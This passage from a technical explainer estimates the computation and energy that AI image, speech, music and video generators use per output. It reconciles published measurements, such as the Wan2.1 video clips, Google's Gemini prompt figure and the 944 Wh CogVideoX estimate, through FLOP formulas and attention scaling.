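So FLOP can predict which of two image settings uses more energy and, for pictures of normal size, roughly how much more. At 16-bit precision, Qwen-Image used between 0.051 and 3.58 Wh per picture, depending only on size, steps and guidance. That is a factor of 70, not three orders of magnitude as stated in the paper. At the top setting, which is also the one in the worked example, the A100 performed about 530 billion FLOP per joule. That is between the figures for the text answer and the video clip, though those both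 came from newer chips and included idle power.

### Why a small model can use more than a large one

Energy per picture varies almost as much between models as between settings. Chung and colleagues measured image models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, each at its default settings, and found that energy per picture varied by a factor of 20. Model size predicted energy use poorly. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion.

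Chung and colleagues attribute this largely to the number of steps, which is 50 for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. Steps alone can't explain it, because the smaller model takes only 1.8 times as many, while the larger has 5.4 times as many parameters. The rest of the difference is probably due to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large also keeping separate weights for text and image tokens. By the formula of Iyengar and colleagues, an image token passes through only about 2.7 billion of its parameters. Multiplying parameters per token by steps gives 75 billion for the small model and 76 billion for the large one. With the amount of arithmetic nearly equal, slightly less efficient use of the chip would be enough to put the smaller model behind.

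Comparing the computing cost of image models therefore requires knowing the number of steps, the passes per step, the tokens per picture and the parameters used for each token. The number in a model's name doesn't reliably indicate any of these.

### Pictures written token by token

A language model can also generate a picture the way it generates text. *Vision-centric generative AI models* describes this design, in which the model predicts a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, one after another. A decoder then converts the finished sequence into pixels.

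A model that generates an image one token at a time passes each token through its parameters once instead of a hundred times. Suppose a model the size of Qwen 3 32B generates an image as 4,096 tokens, as many as Qwen-Image uses. That takes 2 × 32 billion × 4,096, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, plus a few per cent for attention. This is one twenty-sixth of the total for Qwen-Image, even though each token passes through almost five times as many parameters. The computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a coarser grid of 1,024 tokens would take about a quarter as much.

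But the 4,096 passes for such a picture, like those for a long text, have to run one after another. At the textbook's speeds for a model with 30 billion parameters, the picture would take 10 seconds on a nearly idle service and almost a minute and a half on one shared by 256 users.

The advantage in arithmetic also depends on how many passes the diffusion model makes. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* shows how to run a step-distilled version of Qwen-Image in eight steps without guidance. Those eight passes take 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, only about twice as much as writing the 4,096 tokens.

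### Speech: more tokens than the words it contains

A sound recording is a list of air pressure measurements. Generated speech commonly uses 24,000 measurements per second, or 1.44 million per minute. A *neural codec* is an autoencoder that compresses sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a language model can generate them as it does text.

Google bills audio at 25 tokens per second. If that rate reflects the tokens the model really processes, each token stands for 960 measurements, and a minute of speech takes 1,500 tokens. At a normal speaking pace, that minute contains about 150 words, or around 200 text tokens. A model that speaks its answer would then write about 7.5 times as many tokens as one that types it, and do about 7.5 times the arithmetic. The extra tokens encode the voice, intonation and pauses, which are not in the text. The ratio is higher for codecs that describe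 each slice of sound with several tokens, from coarse to fine, unless the model can write those tokens together.

A model with 32 billion parameters would use about 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate a minute of speech. The average answer, at 627 tokens, would last just over three minutes spoken aloud and need about 4,700 audio tokens.

A language model can instead write the answer as text and leave a much smaller model to read it aloud. The speech model Kokoro-82M has 82 million parameters, about 1/390 as many as Qwen 3 32B, and it generates the sound for a whole stretch of text at once instead of token by token. *Pushing CPU Speech Synthesis to the Wall* (2026) runs it on ordinary server processors, without an AI chip. Most of the computing for a spoken answer then goes into generating the text.

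### Music and sound effects

Music models don't start from a text that fixes most of the content, so they have to generate more of it themselves. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) finds three main designs in use. Some systems generate codec tokens one at a time, others fill in many missing tokens in each pass, and others apply diffusion to a latent. A fourth, mixed design uses a language model to plan the piece and a diffusion model to produce the sound.

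Six of the instrumental music systems in the survey were measured running faster than real time. Five use diffusion, alone or in the mixed design, and one fills in missing tokens. None writes its tokens one at a time. This doesn't prove that token-by-token systems are slower, since their developers may not have published measurements, but it is consistent with how diffusion models use the chip. They work on the whole piece in each pass, which keeps the chip busy even for a single user.

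The autoencoder in Stable Audio 3, a family of models that Evans and colleagues released in May 2026, compresses 4,096 consecutive stereo measurements of sound into a single token. At 44,100 measurements per second, that makes 10.76 tokens per second, or 646 per minute. The longest piece the models can make, 6 minutes and 20 seconds, has about 4,090 tokens, almost exactly as many as one 1024 × 1024 picture in Qwen-Image.

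The largest of the models has 2.7 billion parameters. It adds 64 tokens to every piece, so a pass over one minute of music takes 2 × 2.7 billion × 710 FLOP plus attention, or about 3.9 × 10¹² FLOP. Before the developers shortened the process, the models needed 50 to 100 steps. Fifty steps with guidance would take 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about ten times as much as the average text answer and one-seventeenth as much as the picture.

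The finished models need fewer steps. On an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, the largest model takes 1.8 seconds to make 6 minutes and 20 seconds of music. The chip's power limit is about 700 watts, so it used at most about 1,260 joules, or 0.35 Wh. That upper limit works out to about 200 joules per minute of music, close to the 184 joules that Chung and colleagues measured for an average text answer on a newer chip with a full batch.

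Earlier audio diffusion models always processed their maximum length and filled any unused time with silence, so a ten-second sound effect from a model built for two minutes took twelve times as many tokens as necessary. Evans and colleagues trained their models on pieces of varying length so that the computation matches the length requested.

### Measurements of text-to-audio models

Far fewer people have measured the energy use of audio models than of text or image models. *TokWatt*, an open database (Bahi, 2026), contains 134 published energy estimates for 20 tasks, from classifying a sentence to programming with an agent, but none for generating sound.

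Passoni, Ronchini and colleagues (2025), in *Diffused Responsibility*, carried out one of the few systematic studies. They had seven diffusion models generate ten-second clips from text descriptions on an Nvidia A40, an older data-centre chip, and measured the chip's energy. At 100 steps, the times per clip were:

| Model | Parameters | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Make-an-Audio-2 | 937 million | 2.62 |
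| Make-an-Audio | 453 million | 2.63 |
| AudioLDM | 421 million | 2.82 |
| AudioLDM2 | 1.1 billion | 6.06 |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.21 billion | 8.16 |
| Tango | 1.2 billion | 12.06 |
| Tango2 | 1.2 billion | 12.09 |

Parameter count is a weak guide here too. Tango takes 50% longer than Stable Audio Open, which is the same size. Time is also an imperfect proxy for energy, since Make-an-Audio-2 used more energy than its predecessor in the same time. The A40 is limited to 300 watts, so a clip used at most 0.2 Wh with the fastest models and 1 Wh with the slowest.

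When Passoni and colleagues varied the number of steps from 10 to 200, energy use rose linearly for every model, as the formula predicts. Generating several clips at once used less energy per clip, but most of the saving came from going from one clip to two, and batches larger than five saved little more. Text generation keeps gaining efficiency up to batches of hundreds, but diffusion models benefit less because they already process a whole clip in each pass.

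Passoni and colleagues generated sounds for 300 captions and scored them with two automatic measures, one for how well the sound matches the caption and one for how closely the collection resembles real recordings. They looked for the settings that no other setting beat on both energy and quality. Most of these used 10 to 50 steps, only one used 100, and none used 150 or 200. At the high end, the extra steps used more energy without improving the scores, although a careful listener might still hear a difference.

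Newer models use much less energy. Stable Audio 3 needs at most 0.35 Wh for over six minutes of music. Per second of sound, that is between a twenty-fourth and a hundredth of the A40 limits, partly because the chip is a generation newer. *TinyAudio* (2026) doesn't need an AI chip. Its fastest version produces ten seconds of sound in about seven seconds on the equivalent of four processor cores, with some loss of quality compared with the slower version.

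### Where audio falls between text and video

Using the same formula for everything puts the outputs in this order:

| Output | Model and settings | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Average text answer, 627 tokens | Qwen 3 32B | 4 × 10¹³ |
| One minute of speech, 1,500 audio tokens | any model using 32 billion parameters per token | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| One minute of music | Stable Audio 3 large, 50 steps with guidance | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
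| One picture, 1024 × 1024 | Qwen-Image, 50 steps with guidance | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Video clip of about five seconds | WAN2.1-T2V-1.3B | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

Whether speech takes more computation than text depends on the model, and a small speech model like Kokoro-82M would need far less than the text answer. Music's rank is more certain. Even with the full number of steps, a minute of music takes a few hundred times less arithmetic than five seconds of video. Per second of output, it takes about 5,500 times less, although the music model has twice as many parameters. A second of music has 11 tokens and a single picture has 4,096, so a generated soundtrack adds almost nothing to the computation a generated video needs.

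## Video: why length and resolution cost more than proportionally

Many leading video models denoise all the frames of a clip together, using attention to compare each token with every other token in every frame. This keeps the clip consistent. If a model generated each frame separately, a dog might have a different coat in each one. But comparing all the tokens takes a lot of computing, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, and even a short clip has far more tokens than a picture.

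### How many tokens a clip has

The five-second clip in the opening comparison came from the smaller of two text-to-video models in Alibaba's open Wan2.1 family. Like image generators, these models work on a latent. The developers' technical report, *Wan* (2025), describes an autoencoder that shrinks each frame to an eighth of its height and width and merges every four consecutive frames into one *latent frame*. It compresses the first frame on its own, so that it can also handle still pictures. The model then treats each 2 × 2 block of positions in a latent frame as one token. The resulting formula, which Delavande and colleagues also use, is

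**tokens = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)**

where *frames* leaves out the first one. A clip of 81 frames at 720p (1280 × 720 pixels) therefore has (1 + 80 ÷ 4) × 45 × 80, or 75,600, tokens. At 16 frames per second it lasts five seconds. (Delavande and colleagues count the first frame twice, which adds about 1%.)

That is 18 times as many tokens as the 1024 × 1024 picture from Qwen-Image, although the clip has 71 times as many pixels. Merging frames accounts for most of the difference. The number of tokens still grows in proportion to the video's length and resolution. Twice as many frames give about twice as many tokens, and doubling both height and width gives four times as many. Computation grows faster than the number of tokens because of attention.

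### The arithmetic for one clip

For each pair of tokens, attention calculates a relevance score and then uses it to weight the other token's information. Each of these two calculations takes about 2 FLOP per number in a token's list, which over all layers comes to

**attention per pass = 4 × tokens² × width × layers**

The larger of the two models, Wan2.1-T2V-14B, has 14 billion parameters. The model card from Alibaba's Wan team (Wan, 2025) lists a width of 5,120 and 40 layers. The model normally takes 50 denoising steps with guidance, which requires two passes per step, or 100 in total.

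| Part of the calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Parameter term for one pass: 2 × 14 billion × 75,600 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Attention for one pass: 4 × 75,600² × 5,120 × 40 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| One pass | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| One clip: 100 passes | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ |

A single pass over the clip takes as much arithmetic as a complete picture from Qwen-Image with all its 100 passes.

The estimate is slightly too high, because about 2.1 billion of the 14 billion parameters process only the text of the prompt. Leaving them out gives 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. *Sparse VideoGen2* (2025), which tests a way to speed up attention, lists 6.6 × 10¹⁷ for the unmodified model at 720p. The split between the two terms also matches published figures for a later version, Wan2.2-A14B. *Where Compute Matters* (Zatsarynna, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version spends 82% of its computation on self-attention at 720p and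 13% on the layers that process each token separately. The 82% includes the parameters that prepare tokens for comparison. Counted the same way, self-attention also takes 82% of Wan2.1-14B's computation.

### A correction to the chip's efficiency

An H100 should need about 1,500 seconds to generate the large model's clip at the 45.6% utilisation that Delavande and colleagues found for the small model. They measured 1,875 seconds, about a quarter more.

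The most likely explanation is that the 45.6% figure is wrong. Their paper gives the small model 32 layers and a width of 2,048, but Wan's model card gives it 30 layers and a width of 1,536. With the card's dimensions, the small model's clip takes 1.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOP instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁷, which means the chip ran at about 31% of its top speed. *Back to Pixels* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives operation counts for the same small model at other clip sizes, and these also fit the card's dimensions. For the large model's clip, the chip ran at about 35% of its top speed, so the two models used the chip about equally well.

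The small model's clip therefore takes about 3,100 times as much arithmetic as the average text answer, instead of more than 4,000 times. Its arithmetic per joule also falls, from 630 billion FLOP to 440 billion, close to the text answer's 420 billion. The measured seconds and watt-hours do not change.

The mistake has little effect on the paper's tests of how computing cost grows. It inflates the attention term by a factor of 1.4 and the parameter term by 1.5, and because these factors are nearly equal, the fitted utilisation compensated for them.

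The larger model has 11 times as many parameters as the small one, but takes only about five times as much arithmetic and 4.6 times as much energy. The models' dimensions help explain why, since the arithmetic for attention depends on width × layers, which is only 4.4 times as large in the larger model.

### Is the growth really quadratic?

Delavande and colleagues conclude that cost grows with the square of height, width and number of frames, so that doubling any one of them takes about four times as much computation. That would be exact if attention were the whole cost. But when the number of tokens doubles, only the attention term quadruples, while the parameter term merely doubles. Together they give

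**cost factor when tokens double = 2 × (1 + attention's share of the computation)**

Doubling a clip's length multiplies the computation by close to 2 for short clips and by nearly 4 for very long ones. This is because part of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while attention grows with its square. The two parts are equal at parameters ÷ (2 × width × layers) tokens, which is about 34,000 for the 14-billion-parameter model, or about 30,000 if we leave out the parameters that only process the prompt. A 720p clip reaches this point at a little over two seconds.

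| Clip from Wan2.1-14B | Tokens | Attention's share | Cost factor when tokens double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 frames at 832 × 480 | 9,360 | 21% | 2.4 |
| 81 frames at 832 × 480 | 32,760 | 49% | 3.0 |
| 81 frames at 1280 × 720 | 75,600 | 69% | 3.4 |
| One minute at 1280 × 720 | about 900,000 | 96% | 3.9 |

Doubling the length of the five-second 720p clip therefore takes 3.4 times as much computing, rather than four times. Doubling both its height and its width takes 12 times as much, rather than 16.

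A one-minute clip has twelve times as many tokens as the five-second one. The parameter term grows 12-fold and attention 144-fold, so generating the whole minute at once takes about 100 times as much computation. At the measured speed, this would occupy an H100 for more than two days and use about 43 kilowatt-hours. *Wan* reports that attention can take up to 95% of training time once sequences reach a million tokens.

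In an independent test, Song and colleagues counted the operations for a 14-billion-parameter Wan model and timed it on a B200. Increasing the number of tokens 4-fold, from 9,360 to 37,440, increased the computation 6.9-fold and the time 6.8-fold, from 26 to 176 seconds. Quadratic growth would have increased the computation 16-fold. The chip did about 1.2 quadrillion operations per second at both sizes, so on this chip, too, time is nearly proportional to the number of operations.

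Their main experiment shows that computation depends on the number of tokens rather than directly on the number of pixels. They retrained Wan2.1-14B to produce pixels without an autoencoder and made each token cover a larger patch in larger pictures. Increasing the resolution from 832 × 480 to 1664 × 960 then left the number of tokens unchanged and added only 17% to the computation. But the new model doesn't merge frames, so a 21-frame clip at the smaller size takes 5.8 times as much computation as with the original model. At the larger size, the two models need almost the same amount.

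### What happened when researchers varied the settings

Delavande and colleagues tested their formula on the small Wan model by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted energy and time with the measured values. For each setting, they discarded two warm-up runs and then measured five more. A single prompt was enough because the software pads or cuts every prompt to 512 tokens.

| Setting | Range | Average error, energy | Average error, time |
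|---|---|---|---|
| Frame size | 256 × 256 to 3520 × 1980 | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Number of frames | 4 to 100 | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| Denoising steps | 1 to 200 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Energy and time rose in direct proportion to the number of steps, as with the audio generators, so halving the steps halves both. The formula's errors are larger for frame size and number of frames, but still small for such wide ranges. At the largest frame size, a clip has about 570,000 tokens and, by the formula, would take the chip more than five hours to generate.

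The curves look quadratic mainly because the tested model is small. In the small Wan model, attention overtakes the parameter term at about 14,000 tokens, and most of the tested clips were well above that. At 75,600 tokens, attention makes up 84% of the computation, and doubling the frames multiplies the total by 3.7. A larger model's curves would have looked less quadratic over the same range.

### Seven models at their default settings

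Delavande and colleagues also ran seven open models at their default settings, with 50 prompts each. The energy figures include the host computer's processor and memory.

| Model | Steps | Frame size | Frames | Seconds to generate | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 512 × 512 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.14 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 40 | 704 × 512 | 121 | 9.7 | 3.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 50 | 720 × 480 | 49 | 51 | 9.7 Wh |
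| CogVideoX-5B | 50 | 720 × 480 | 49 | 124 | 25 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 64 | 848 × 480 | 84 | 263 | 52 Wh |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 50 | 1280 × 720 | 81 | 410 | 90 Wh |
| Wan2.1-14B | 50 | 1280 × 720 | 81 | 1,875 | 415 Wh |

Energy use per clip varied by a factor of nearly 3,000 between the models. The clips themselves were very different, though. AnimateDiff, which used the least energy, makes 1.6 seconds of small video in four steps. Per second of video, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 900.

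Model size explains only part of the gap. The small Wan model used more energy than Mochi, a much larger model that makes smaller frames. LTX-Video makes the most frames of any model in the comparison and uses 3.7 Wh. *Sparse Forcing* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites LTX-Video as an example of a highly compressed latent, which means fewer tokens for the same picture. Chung and colleagues, using other hardware, found that CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than Wan2.1-14B, largely because of its higher default resolution.

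The widely quoted 90 Wh for the small Wan model is for a 720p clip, but Wan's model card recommends 480p because the model had little training at 720p and its results there are less stable. At 832 × 480, the same 81 frames take 4.4 times less arithmetic, so the clip would need about 20 Wh if the chip ran equally efficiently.

All seven sets of measurements come from one type of chip, the H100. The researchers calculate that video should be compute-bound on other chips too, because the clips have tens of thousands of tokens and a few hundred to about 1,200 are enough to make the chips they list compute-bound. The B200 timings from Song and colleagues support this, but they don't show how much energy other chips use.

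The measurements used the plain public code, without two optimisations that *Wan* reports for the large Wan model. Reusing results between denoising steps sped the model up by a factor of 1.62, and running attention on 8-bit numbers sped it up by a factor of more than 1.27. A company with its own optimised code could use considerably less energy for the same clip.

Delavande and colleagues didn't rate the quality of the clips, so a buyer can't tell from the table whether a clip that takes 415 Wh is better than one that takes 4 Wh. They also left out sound, which commercial systems such as Google's Veo generate along with the picture, but that omission probably matters least.

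### Making long videos in pieces

Few people would wait two days for one minute of video. Models for longer videos therefore generate one piece at a time and use earlier pieces as context for the next. The software keeps finished pieces in a key-value cache, as it does for text, but the model still denoises each new piece over several steps. The attention for one piece is

**4 × tokens in the piece × (tokens in the piece + tokens in the look-back) × width × layers**

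Generating a video in pieces doesn't by itself solve the problem. If the model attends to all the earlier pieces each time it generates a new one, each piece takes more computation than the last, and *HeadCast* (2026) points out that total attention still grows with the square of the length. *ReelCache* (2026) describes the remedy, a rolling window in which the software adds each new piece's keys and values to the cache and deletes the oldest. Once the window is full, every piece takes the same amount of computation, so a video twice as long takes only twice as much.

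For Wan2.1-14B at 720p, with pieces of five seconds and the same number of steps, the formula gives these costs as multiples of a single five-second clip:

| Method | One minute | Two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole video in one piece | 103 | 404 |
| Pieces that look back at everything | 57 | 214 |
| Pieces that look back at one piece | 20 | 40 |

Even with the rolling window, a minute of video takes 20 times as much computing as five seconds, though it is only 12 times as long, because the model has to compare each piece with the one before.

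Real systems use much shorter pieces. *Reference Forcing* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes LongLive, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that generates three latent frames at a time, or about three quarters of a second. Attention for each piece covers that piece, the two before it and the first piece of the video. At 832 × 480 that makes 18,720 tokens, however long the video gets. With the dimensions of the small Wan model, one denoising pass over a full minute takes about a twelfth of the arithmetic needed to process the minute as a single piece.

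The window also limits memory use. Xu and colleagues calculate that storing the keys and values for one minute of video from a 1.3-billion-parameter model would take 44.9 gigabytes, 17 times as much as the model's parameters.

Higher resolutions put more tokens in each window. Twelve latent frames at 720p contain 43,200 tokens, enough for attention to take more than half the computation in the 14-billion-parameter model. A shorter window would reduce the computation but also remove context that the model needs to keep the video coherent.

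### How videos drift

A video model with a short window stores only the most recent frames and, as *TetherCache* (2026) notes, cannot use anything earlier. A character who is off screen for longer than the window may come back with a different face.

Small errors also build up, because the model continues from frames it made itself and a slight mistake in one piece becomes part of the context for the next. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a red jacket that slowly turns orange. When a model generates a clip in one piece, early and late frames influence each other in every denoising step, but when it works forwards, no later frame can correct an earlier error, according to *Goodbye Drift* (2026). Colour, contrast and texture gradually get worse. *Pyramid Forcing* (2026) adds that once a video runs past the model's training length, objects may become distorted or the picture may collapse.

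LongLive keeps the first piece of the video available to the model throughout, because that piece contains no accumulated errors, but its videos still drift. Making the model pay more attention to the first piece keeps the subject more stable but takes attention away from the recent frames, which carry the movement. Since a video with no movement would be perfectly consistent, a high consistency score can hide this loss. Zhao and colleagues measured the trade-off on one-minute videos, and the variant with the highest consistency had 36% less motion than LongLive.

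Their own method gives the first piece a separate attention calculation, so it no longer competes with recent frames. A learned gate switches this off for anything that wasn't in the first piece. The software also adjusts older stored values towards the matching values in the first piece. The method kept the amount of motion about the same as in LongLive. Over two-minute videos, after the first five seconds, the subject lost about 30% less of its similarity to the first frame. Seven viewers preferred the method's one-minute videos to those of five other methods in 78% of comparisons.

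The researchers also show two-hour examples. At 832 × 480 and 16 frames per second, a two-hour video has about 45 million tokens, far more than any model could compare in one piece. But the first piece serves as a reference only for what appears in it, so the model has no reference for keeping a person's appearance stable if they enter in the tenth minute. Scenes with several similar-looking people also remain difficult.

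## Measured costs side by side, and why estimates disagree

Published figures for the energy used to produce a single AI output range from about 0.05 Wh for a chat answer to 944 Wh for a five-second video clip. Nearly all come from researchers who ran open models on test machines. The main exception is Google's study of its own service, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which puts the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 Wh.

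| Output | Energy | Source | Model | Chip | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer, 717 tokens | 0.05 Wh | Chung and colleagues | average of open models | B200 | AI chips, efficient batch |
| Median chat prompt | 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues | Gemini | Google's production machines | servers, idle machines, cooling |
| Answer with reasoning, 6,988 tokens | 1.3 Wh | Chung and colleagues | average of open models | B200 | AI chips, efficient batch |
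| Picture, 1024 × 1024 | 3.6 Wh | Iyengar and colleagues | Qwen-Image, 50 steps with guidance | A100 | AI chip, without idle power |
| Ten-second sound effect | at most 0.2 to 1 Wh | Passoni and colleagues | seven open models | A40 | AI chip, from time and power limit |
| Music, 6 min 20 s | at most 0.35 Wh | Evans and colleagues | Stable Audio 3, largest | H200 | AI chip, from time and power limit |
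| Video clip, default settings | 7 to 322 Wh | Chung and colleagues | several open models | B200 | AI chips |
| Video clip, 5.4 s at 720p | 90 Wh | Delavande and colleagues | Wan2.1-1.3B | H100 | AI chip, processor, memory |
| Video clip, 5.4 s at 720p | 415 Wh | Delavande and colleagues | Wan2.1-14B | H100 | AI chip, processor, memory |

Video has the highest measured energy use, but text and images overlap. In tests that MIT Technology Review published in May 2025, the chips used 57 joules for an answer from Llama 3.1 8B and 3,353 joules for one from Llama 3.1 405B, which has 50 times as many parameters. An image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium took 1,141 joules, a third as much as the larger model's answer (quoted in Masley, *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*). Energy use also depends on the input. Chung and colleagues found that text answers to questions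 about images used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as answers to text questions, and answers to questions about videos used 1.3 to 15 times as much.

The range for video, originally given as 26 kilojoules to 1.16 megajoules, mostly reflects differences in what the models produce. HunyuanVideo is at the top because it makes 129 frames at 720p. It used four times as much energy as Wan2.1-14B, which Chung and colleagues ran at 832 × 480, so the Wan clip must have taken about 80 Wh. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh of chip energy for the same Wan model, but at 720p, which takes 3.8 times as much arithmetic. Scaled down to the smaller frame, their figure is 95 Wh, so the two groups agree to within about a fifth despite using different chips and software.

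Frame size may also explain why two Hugging Face publications disagree. *How Much Power does a SOTA Open Video Model Use?* (2025) gives a top figure of "over 100 Wh", while the paper by Delavande and colleagues, published two months later and covering many of the same models, gives 415 Wh. At 832 × 480, the large Wan model would need about 110 Wh including the processor and memory, which is close to the earlier figure.

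### How Google measured a prompt

Elsworth and colleagues started by listing every model that serves the Gemini app, including the small ones that classify and route prompts. They identified the machines running those models and read the power at the machines' power supplies over a day or longer. The calculation is then

**energy per prompt = machine power × time assigned × data-centre overhead ÷ number of prompts**

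The time assigned includes idle time, because Google keeps spare machines ready for sudden peaks in demand. In May 2025 the 0.24 Wh consisted of 0.14 Wh for active AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the host computers' processors and memory, 0.02 Wh for idle machines and 0.02 Wh for cooling and other overhead. The figure leaves out training, data storage, the user's device and the network outside the data centre.

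Google's researchers also calculated energy use per prompt using a typical benchmark's method. They counted only the active AI chips, and only in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. This gave 0.10 Wh for the same service in the same month, less than half the full figure.

Test conditions can make an even bigger difference. Elsworth and colleagues compared published results for Llama 3.1 70B and found that one method gave about 1.7 Wh per prompt and another about 0.28 Wh. This may be partly because some benchmarks run only one request at a time.

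Elsworth and colleagues calculated Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt by finding the average energy per prompt for each model, ranking the models, and taking the average of whichever model served the middle prompt. The result isn't the energy of a middle prompt, and it is a poor guide to the energy used by long ones. They chose this method because a small share of prompts, some with very high token counts, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The mean is therefore probably higher, and multiplying 0.24 Wh by the total number of prompts would probably underestimate Google's consumption. The paper also doesn't give the length of the answers, so outsiders can't convert the figure into energy per token.

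Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Model improvements account for a factor of 23 and better use of the machines for 1.4. The reduction implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. That is much higher than the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated for a typical query to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released that same month. Part of Google's saving comes from smaller models such as Gemini Flash, which it trains to imitate larger ones. If more prompts go to a smaller model, the median falls even though no individual model has become more efficient. So the factor of 33 describes the whole service and can't be read as the fall in energy needed to produce the same answer.

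### Why video takes 2,000 times as much energy as text, or 265 times

*The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a report by the climate consultancy Carbon Trust, puts the energy use of a five-second video at "two orders of magnitude" above that of a simple text query, meaning hundreds of times as much. Delavande and colleagues put the ratio at 2,000. The ratios differ because the two sources compare the same 90 Wh clip, from the small Wan model, with different text answers. Sasha Luccioni co-wrote the Delavande paper and sat on the report's expert group.

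| Text baseline | Energy | The 90 Wh clip uses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of text models in a 2024 paper, used by Delavande and colleagues | 0.047 Wh | 1,900 times as much |
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 375 times |
| Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o | 0.3 Wh | 300 times |
| Sam Altman's figure for ChatGPT, used by Carbon Trust | 0.34 Wh | 265 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with cooling and other equipment | 1.9 Wh | 48 times |

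None of these baselines is wrong in itself. The lowest is close to the 0.05 Wh that Chung and colleagues measured for open models run in efficient batches. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the 0.34 Wh figure in a blog post without explaining what it covers, so it is the weakest of the five.

The ratios in the middle of the table also mix two ways of counting. Google's 0.24 Wh for a prompt includes cooling and idle machines, but the 90 Wh for the clip doesn't. Counting only active AI chips in both cases gives 79 Wh for the clip and 0.14 Wh for the prompt, a ratio of about 560. Several hundred is therefore a better estimate than 2,000 for a commercial chatbot, though 2,000 is reasonable for a small open model with a full batch.

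Carbon Trust then tested how much a clip's carbon footprint depends on the assumptions. Using the prediction formula of Delavande and colleagues, it varied the frame size, the number of frames, the number of denoising steps, the electricity supply and the share of the model's training emissions assigned to each clip. A 5.4-second clip at 720p, generated on the US grid, came to between 49 and 88 grams of CO₂ equivalent. Most of that spread comes from the training share, which Carbon Trust set at 10%, 50% or 100% of the emissions from generating the clip. It had to guess these percentages because it had asked all the leading developers for data and received no substantive reply.

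Frame size has a larger effect. For an eight-second clip at 24 frames per second, the formula gives 381 Wh of chip energy at 720p and 1,847 Wh at 1080p, nearly five times as much for 2.25 times the pixels. The electricity supply matters about as much, since a kilowatt-hour causes 410 grams of emissions in the United States and 64 in France. These estimates are all extrapolated from one open model with 1.3 billion parameters, a limitation Carbon Trust itself warns about. The range of 49 to 88 grams shouldn't be taken as the range for commercial video services.

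### The clip that used 944 Wh

The best-known figure for AI video is far higher. In the same May 2025 article, James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart reported that the CogVideoX model used 3.4 million joules, or 944 Wh, to generate five seconds of video. Tech Newsday's *AI workloads driving surge in data centre electricity use, report finds* (2026) presented this as a new finding ten months later. Wilkins, in *How Much Electricity It Actually Takes to Use AI May Surprise You*, mistakenly calls the video model "Code Carbon", which is a tool for measuring energy.

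Delavande and colleagues measured 21.6 Wh of chip energy for a clip from CogVideoX-5B, 44 times less than the article's 944 Wh, but the two clips almost certainly came from different versions of the model. The article describes a version from August 2024, which made grainy video at eight frames per second, and a larger one launched three months later. The 944 Wh figure is for the later version. Willison (2025) had to guess which CogVideoX model the article meant, but the dates fit CogVideoX1.5. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists its release under 8 November 2024.

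CogVideoX-5B makes clips of 49 frames at 720 × 480 pixels. The newer version makes frames of 1360 × 768 pixels, and five seconds at 16 frames per second takes about 80 of them, so the clip has about five times as many pixels. The extra pixels make generation slower. The developers report that, on one H100, a clip from CogVideoX-5B takes about 90 seconds, according to Hugging Face's *CogVideoX 2b*, and five seconds of video from the newer version takes 550 seconds.

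The other known difference is the equipment covered. For text and images, O'Donnell and Crownhart doubled the measured chip energy to allow for cooling and the rest of the data centre. They probably did the same for video, since they add all three together in a later example. (Google's measurements imply a factor of 1.72, so doubling is a little high but not unreasonable.) Together these differences explain part of the gap:

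| Step | Factor | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B, AI chip only | | 21.6 Wh |
| Newer version, going by the developers' timings | 6.1 | 132 Wh |
| Doubling for the rest of the data centre | 2 | 264 Wh |
| Unexplained | 3.6 | 944 Wh |

Other measurements also suggest that 944 Wh is too high. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, CogVideoX 1.5 came between Wan2.1-14B and HunyuanVideo, so it used between 80 and 322 Wh of chip energy. Half of 944 Wh is 472 Wh, well above that range. An H100 at full power would take 40 minutes to use 472 Wh, but the developers' timing is nine minutes. The test that produced the 944 Wh figure may have used more frames than its description suggests (the newer version can also make ten-second clips), or the software may have kept part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which slows the chip down. About 260 Wh is more plausible, though it applies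 only to this model at one frame size.

The figures for the older version, by contrast, agree reasonably well. The article gives 109,000 joules, or 30 Wh, and Delavande and colleagues measured 25 Wh for CogVideoX-5B, including the processor and memory.

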